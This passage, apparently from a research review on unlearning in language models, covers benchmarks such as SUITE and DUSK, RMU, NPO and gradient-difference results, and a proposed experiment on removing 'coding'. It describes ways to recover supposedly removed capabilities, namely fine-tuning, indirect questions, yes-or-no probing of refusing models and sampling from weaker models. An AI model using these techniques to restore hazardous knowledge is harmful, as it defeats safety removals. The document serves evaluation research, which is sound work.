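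Which trend matters more depends on who controls the weights. If a company keeps them private, users can't fine-tune the model freely, and the company wants a large deficit. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable data can fine-tune the model to make up the deficit, though the data may be hard to obtain. According to Marosi and Antal, the models that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data recovered with less than 0.2 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining, but 0.2 per cent of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 20 billion tokens. There may not be that much text on a narrow hazardous subject. A capable model may need less, however, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

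Corpus support also limits what a better classifier can achieve. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that other tokens can also improve medical ability. They suggest filtering tokens by their measured influence on the capability instead. This would catch more of the support, but in chess much of the support came from ordinary positions in which the king happened to be at risk. In medicine, the equivalent could include a lot of biology, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

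## Whether forgetting reaches beyond the dataset

A developer who removes medicine from a model and wants to keep biology has to check how far the removal extended. If it took away the capability itself, scores should fall on every valid test of it, including tests that look nothing like the forget set, and stay the same on everything else. Most of the evidence on this concerns facts, because writing fifteen questions about one fact is much easier than writing fifteen tests of one skill.

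### Too little and too much

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a removal can go wrong. *Under-forgetting* means that the target knowledge comes back when somebody asks for it differently. This is hard to prevent because a forget set is finite, but forgetting has to cover every way of asking about its contents. *Over-forgetting* means that the model loses knowledge outside the target, which is hard to prevent because nobody can list everything else the model knows and should keep.

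They conclude that the retain set determines what the model forgets. Suppose a team wants to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch, and its retain set never mentions the shuttle. The training then doesn't distinguish between forgetting the disaster and forgetting anything that contains the word "Challenger". Similarly, if a team removes coding and leaves logic out of its retain set, what happens to logic depends on the unlearning method.

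Their benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics with 25 facts each. Each fact has a direct question (how many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?), a reverse question (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?) and an indirect question that doesn't name the topic (how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?). Each question has fifteen variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it. Other questions test for over-forgetting by asking about the same shuttle before the disaster, increasingly distant topics, or other uses of the name "Challenger", such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

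Peleg and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the disaster using a simpler dataset, which had only direct questions to forget and related topics to keep. They then repeated this with SUITE's training questions. The table shows the percentage of facts about the disaster that the model still revealed and the percentage of questions on other topics that it answered correctly. Gradient difference trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to refuse.

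| Method | Revealed by direct questions, simpler data | Revealed by any question, simpler data | Revealed by any question, SUITE data | Other questions correct, simpler data | Other questions correct, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| **RMU** | 4 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| **NPO** | 16 | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| **Gradient difference** | 0 | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
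| **JensUn++** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

After RMU with the simpler data, the model seemed to have forgotten nearly everything, but it revealed 80 per cent of the facts when questioned indirectly. It could no longer answer any of the questions about the shuttle that did not concern the disaster, although the original model had answered 44 per cent of them. The damage was apparently tied to the word "Challenger", since RMU disrupted answers wherever the word was capitalised and had no effect where it was in lower case. When asked which letter in "Challenger" repeats first, the model produced nonsense.

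The reverse questions are the weakest part of this evidence. A model can name the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds just from the fact that Challenger broke apart, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has retained the 73 seconds. SUITE's training data also include reworded reverse questions, so part of the improvement comes from training on the test's format. The indirect questions are a fairer test because they appear in neither training set. With NPO, direct and indirect questions together revealed 28 per cent of the facts after training on the simpler data and 12 per cent after training on SUITE's. With RMU, the figure fell only from 80 to 68 per cent.

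### Knowledge on both sides of the line

A set of Python exercises also contains arithmetic, ordinary English and step-by-step procedures, all of which the retain set should contain too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test what happens to such shared material. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else.

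The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all five documents, then tried nine unlearning methods to remove one document. Because the professors are fictional, they could also train a comparison model that had never seen that document. This is the retraining standard, which can almost never be applied to a real capability. The comparison model scored 5 out of 100 on the twelve professors unique to the removed document and 98 on the sixty shared ones, measured by how closely its answers matched the correct wording. The unlearned models scored between 24 and 55 on the twelve, and between 34 and 74 on the sixty. Every method therefore left too much information about the twelve and removed too much about the sixty, which the other four documents still supported.

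Some of this damage follows from the design, since Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the model's score on knowledge found only in the other documents fell below 70. But with eight of the nine methods, the shared knowledge fell by a larger proportion than the knowledge found only in the other documents, and with RMU both fell about equally. Being in the forget set evidently harmed the shared knowledge, even though it also appeared in four retained documents. If skills behave like these facts, unlearning a set of coding exercises could damage the reading and arithmetic they involve, even when the retain set contains plenty of both.

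### Refusals and broken programs

A model that refuses to discuss the Challenger disaster may still contain information about it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested for this while looking for a method that removes a capability from a finished model, withstands attempts to restore it and leaves neighbouring skills intact. No method they tested did all three, in experiments that used harmless substitutes for hazardous knowledge and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

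In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each one. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models favoured it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the intact model, so they still had nearly all the knowledge.

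But a user would have gained nothing from this trick. Over all 159 facts, including those whose true answer was missing from the list, the refusing models picked correctly 83.7 per cent of the time, while the small model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2 per cent of the time. The result shows that the facts survived in the refusing models, but they were easy enough that almost any model could supply them. RMU gave a similar result. The deepest edits reduced the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47 and 60 per cent, yet yes-or-no questions still identified every true answer. All 24 versions of RMU also did more damage elsewhere than Proud and Fram allowed.

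Proud and Fram tried to remove a skill, programming in Perl, from Qwen3-8B. They ran the programs the model wrote to see whether they worked, and allowed the success rates for Python and for Bash, a language for shell scripts, to fall by no more than 10 percentage points each. When RMU edited every layer of the network, success in Perl declined slowly from 94 per cent to 46 per cent and then dropped to 11 per cent within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs with an automatic stopping rule, success in Bash fell by more than the limit before Perl had fallen far enough. The same happened in all five of another set of runs, in which they added Bash examples to the retain set.

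Editing a single layer worked better. All five runs reached the target without breaking the limits on Python and Bash. But the target was to lose only a little over half of the original success in Perl, and Proud and Fram had chosen the layer with hindsight. After training on a handful of examples, all five models also regained at least half of what they had lost. Rounding can also wipe out gentle edits, because developers often release a model with less precise numbers than they used in training. In early Perl runs with two other methods, the fall in token likelihood in the released versions was between a seventh and a half of what Proud and Fram had measured during training.

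Token likelihood was a poor guide to whether the programs worked. At the same likelihood threshold, models unlearned with NPO had lost 8 to 15 per cent of their success in Perl, while those unlearned with RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, had lost 76 to 93 per cent. This weakens the ablation results of Pochinkov and Schoots and of Armstrong and colleagues, who measured the loss of coding ability by how well a model predicts code.

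### Do differently unlearned models make the same mistakes?

Campbell and Fiske test for convergence by checking whether two measures of one ability agree. By the same reasoning, if two forget sets represent one capability, unlearning with either should produce models that fail the same questions. Equal scores aren't enough to show this, because two models can each lose half their correct answers without losing the same ones.

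Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, made this comparison for hazardous biology. They altered the WMDP forget set by masking 30 per cent of its tokens, by having a language model rewrite it, or by rewriting it with one of two hidden watermarks. They then applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with each version. Accuracy fell from 64 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent in every case. To compare the mistakes, they took the set $E_A$ of questions that one model got wrong and the set $E_B$ for another, and calculated

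$$J = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|},$$

the share of all the questions missed by either model that both missed. Each altered version shared over 93 per cent of its errors with the original.

Models that get most questions wrong will share many errors by chance, so that figure needs a baseline. If two models each fail a share $e$ of the questions independently, the expected overlap is $e/(2-e)$, which is about 0.52 for $e = 0.68$. A fairer baseline is about 0.62, which assumes that both models still fail the 36 per cent of questions that Zephyr failed before unlearning, and that each independently fails half of the rest. The observed 0.93 is far higher, so the agreement isn't due to chance alone. It could still be due to guessing habits, because a broken model that always picks option A gets the same questions wrong whatever it has forgotten. Comparing these models with one that had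 unlearned an unrelated subject and scored equally badly would help to rule this out.

The altered forget sets are also versions of one text. The rewritten set kept about 95 per cent of the original's key terms, and the masked set kept 89 per cent. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar measures of a trait, whereas validity requires agreement between very different ones. By that standard, Wang and colleagues showed that this removal is reliable, since the forget sets are very similar.

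Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, came closer to testing validity. They compared the experts' forget set for biology with three they made separately: textbook passages written by a language model, passages filtered from large text collections, and lists of key facts generated from the word "biosecurity". The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that two models answered correctly after RMU.

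| Forget set | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| **Experts' papers** | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| **Generated textbook** | 30.9 | 49.2 |
| **Filtered passages** | 31.7 | 56.7 |
| **Generated key facts** | 45.7 | 71.2 |

In Mistral, three quite different collections had the same effect, which is good evidence that they affected a common target. That target could still be the field's vocabulary, as the coreset experiments also suggested. In Llama, the four collections produced four different results. Some removals may have used milder settings, because Zhu and colleagues chose the settings for each one by weighing forgetting against general performance. With another unlearning method, the textbook lowered Llama's score to 37.7 per cent. The results therefore don't prove that hazardous biology is one thing in Mistral and several in Llama. Zhu and colleagues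 also compared only scores, so we don't know whether the three Mistral models failed the same questions.

Forgetting can fail to carry over even from one question to another about the same fact. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) extracted claims from scientific papers and turned them into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion-and-reason questions. They split the questions into two forget sets about the same claims, then used gradient difference on the first set to unlearn computer science claims from a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of exact answers fell from 94 to 58 per cent on the first set, but only from 89 to 88 per cent on the second.

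In some runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores fell on both sets. After NPO on the first set of medical claims, exact answers dropped from 72 to 27 per cent on that set and from 56 to 15 per cent on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, also fell from 65 to 47 per cent, so both drops may have occurred only because the model had become worse at answering exam questions. A drop on both sets is therefore weak evidence that forgetting reaches beyond the dataset, unless scores on unrelated tests in the same format hold up.

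### Which facts survive

The facts a model loses can also follow a pattern that the average score hides. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied facts about Harry Potter and about American senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, they drew a network linking people, places and events that the source texts mention together, and they scored every question on the well-connected names in it. They call this score entanglement. It describes the texts and the question, whereas elsewhere in this field the term refers to what two domains share inside a model.

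Before unlearning, models answered well-connected questions more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method trains the model to replace the target facts with generic continuations, and it weakened the correlations to 0.16 to 0.33. After the other method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the correlations were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. For Harry Potter, average recall was almost the same after both methods, at 14.8 and 13.1 per cent, even though they had spared different facts.

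Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to mention more of these names without changing their meaning. This raised recall from 11 to 69 per cent for the first method but lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent for gradient ascent. They take this as proof that entanglement affects what survives, but the rewriting changed only the clues in the question, not the fact or its place in the network. An extra name may help a model that has merely learned to give a bland answer, and may trigger the failure in a model that gradient ascent has trained to do badly whenever those names appear. The latter would be the same kind of effect as "Challenger" has on a model trained with RMU. Either way, testing a target with only one wording can miss much of what remains.

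### Is it enough to lose the ability to produce?

Someone could object that these tests ask too much. Recognising a correct answer and producing one are different abilities, as anyone knows who can recognise a face but can't draw it. A user who wants a working program needs a model that writes one, so a model that can only judge programs has lost something real. Proud and Fram found such a split in facts about film directors. After they had stripped the refusals from five specially defended models, these wrote the right name for 0 to 46 per cent of the questions, compared with 57 to 61 per cent for models without the defence. They still ranked the right director first of four at least 94 per cent of the time. (The two figures come from different questions, and Proud and Fram rejected any attack that pushed recognition below 90 per cent, so recognition could not have come out low.)

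Among people, the abilities to recognise and to produce a correct answer are closely correlated, at least in school examinations. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed an American computer science examination and found that a single factor was the most economical explanation of performance on both formats. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, likewise found that the written sections in computer science and chemistry mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. But these studies compare pupils, and their results don't rule out that damage to a model could remove one ability and leave the other. If a damaged model could still recognise answers but not produce them, that would be only a single dissociation, and recognition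 may have survived simply because it is easier.

The objection is right that a developer can claim to have removed program writing if the model can no longer write programs in any language or format. It is less reassuring about safety, because a model that still recognises correct programs can make up for being unable to write them when suggestions are easy to get. If a weaker model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts will include a solution 89 per cent of the time, and a model that can pick out that solution has recovered most of the lost ability. The objection also doesn't cover the failures on SUITE, where the model had to write every answer itself. After RMU, it answered indirect questions with facts it had seemed to forget when asked directly.

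### A design for testing "coding"

A team could combine these checks in a single experiment to test whether "coding" is one removable skill. It would use two forget sets that share no language, task or source, such as Python exercises with solutions and faulty shell scripts with their repairs. Both removals would use the same retain set, containing mathematics, logic, technical prose and structured text such as tables, so that the team decides where the boundary lies before it starts. The team would save the model often during training and compare the two removals at the point where each has lowered the model's score by, say, 80 per cent on new tests of the same kind as its forget set.

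The team would test writing and repair in both Python and shell, to see whether the damage follows the task or the language, and repeat both tasks in Rust, which neither forget set contains. It would run every program instead of relying on token likelihood. It would also ask the model to predict a program's output, explain a program in words and choose the working one of two programs. Multiple-choice answers need scoring by both the option's letter and its text, because the scoring method can change the conclusion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that further training restored an unlearned model's accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but not to the same degree when they were scored by text. Tests with the same formats but no code would show whether the format affects the scores, and tests of arithmetic, word problems and logic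 would show the effect on neighbouring skills.

The tests need controls. One would change randomly chosen weights in the same layers by the same amount, repeated several times. Another would use the same unlearning method on an unrelated subject, such as the history of pottery, until general performance had fallen as much. Proud and Fram's work shows why these controls matter. They tried a method that locates the features behind a concept before editing them, and the edited models resisted retraining better than models unlearned with RMU. But several edits to randomly chosen features also resisted retraining, so the resistance alone doesn't show that locating the concept helped.

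The results would form a damage matrix. With the control damage subtracted from every figure, the team could calculate how far the first forget set, $A$, reaches into the territory of the second, $B$:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{fall on } B\text{'s tests after removal with } A}{\text{fall on } B\text{'s tests after removal with } B}.$$

A value near 1 in both directions would mean that using either set alone has about the same effect as using both. The invented figures below give the percentage of the original score lost, and they show the opposite result.

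| Removal | Writing Python | Repairing shell scripts | Writing Rust | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Python exercises** | 80 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| **Shell repairs** | 12 | 80 | 11 | 9 |
| **Control** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Here $T_{A \to B} = (10-6)/(80-6) \approx 0.05$, and the figure in the other direction is about 0.07. The removals lower the Rust score hardly more than the control does. If the two models' new errors on Rust also overlapped no more than those of two control models with the same score, this would be strong evidence against treating coding as a single construct, at least in that model. One such result wouldn't be conclusive, because the removals might only have blocked certain answers. The team should therefore repeat the experiment with a method that deletes weights and with several separately trained models. If the pattern held, the team would do better to treat Python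 writing and shell repair as separate targets.

If removing Python writing also removed shell repair but the reverse did not happen, repair would seem to depend on something that writing also uses, and the two would form a cluster. If performance on Python, shell and Rust all fell, and mathematics fell just as far, then both forget sets would have led to the removal of the same thing, which is broader than coding. The team would then have good evidence of a common ability, but no way yet to remove coding without also removing that ability.
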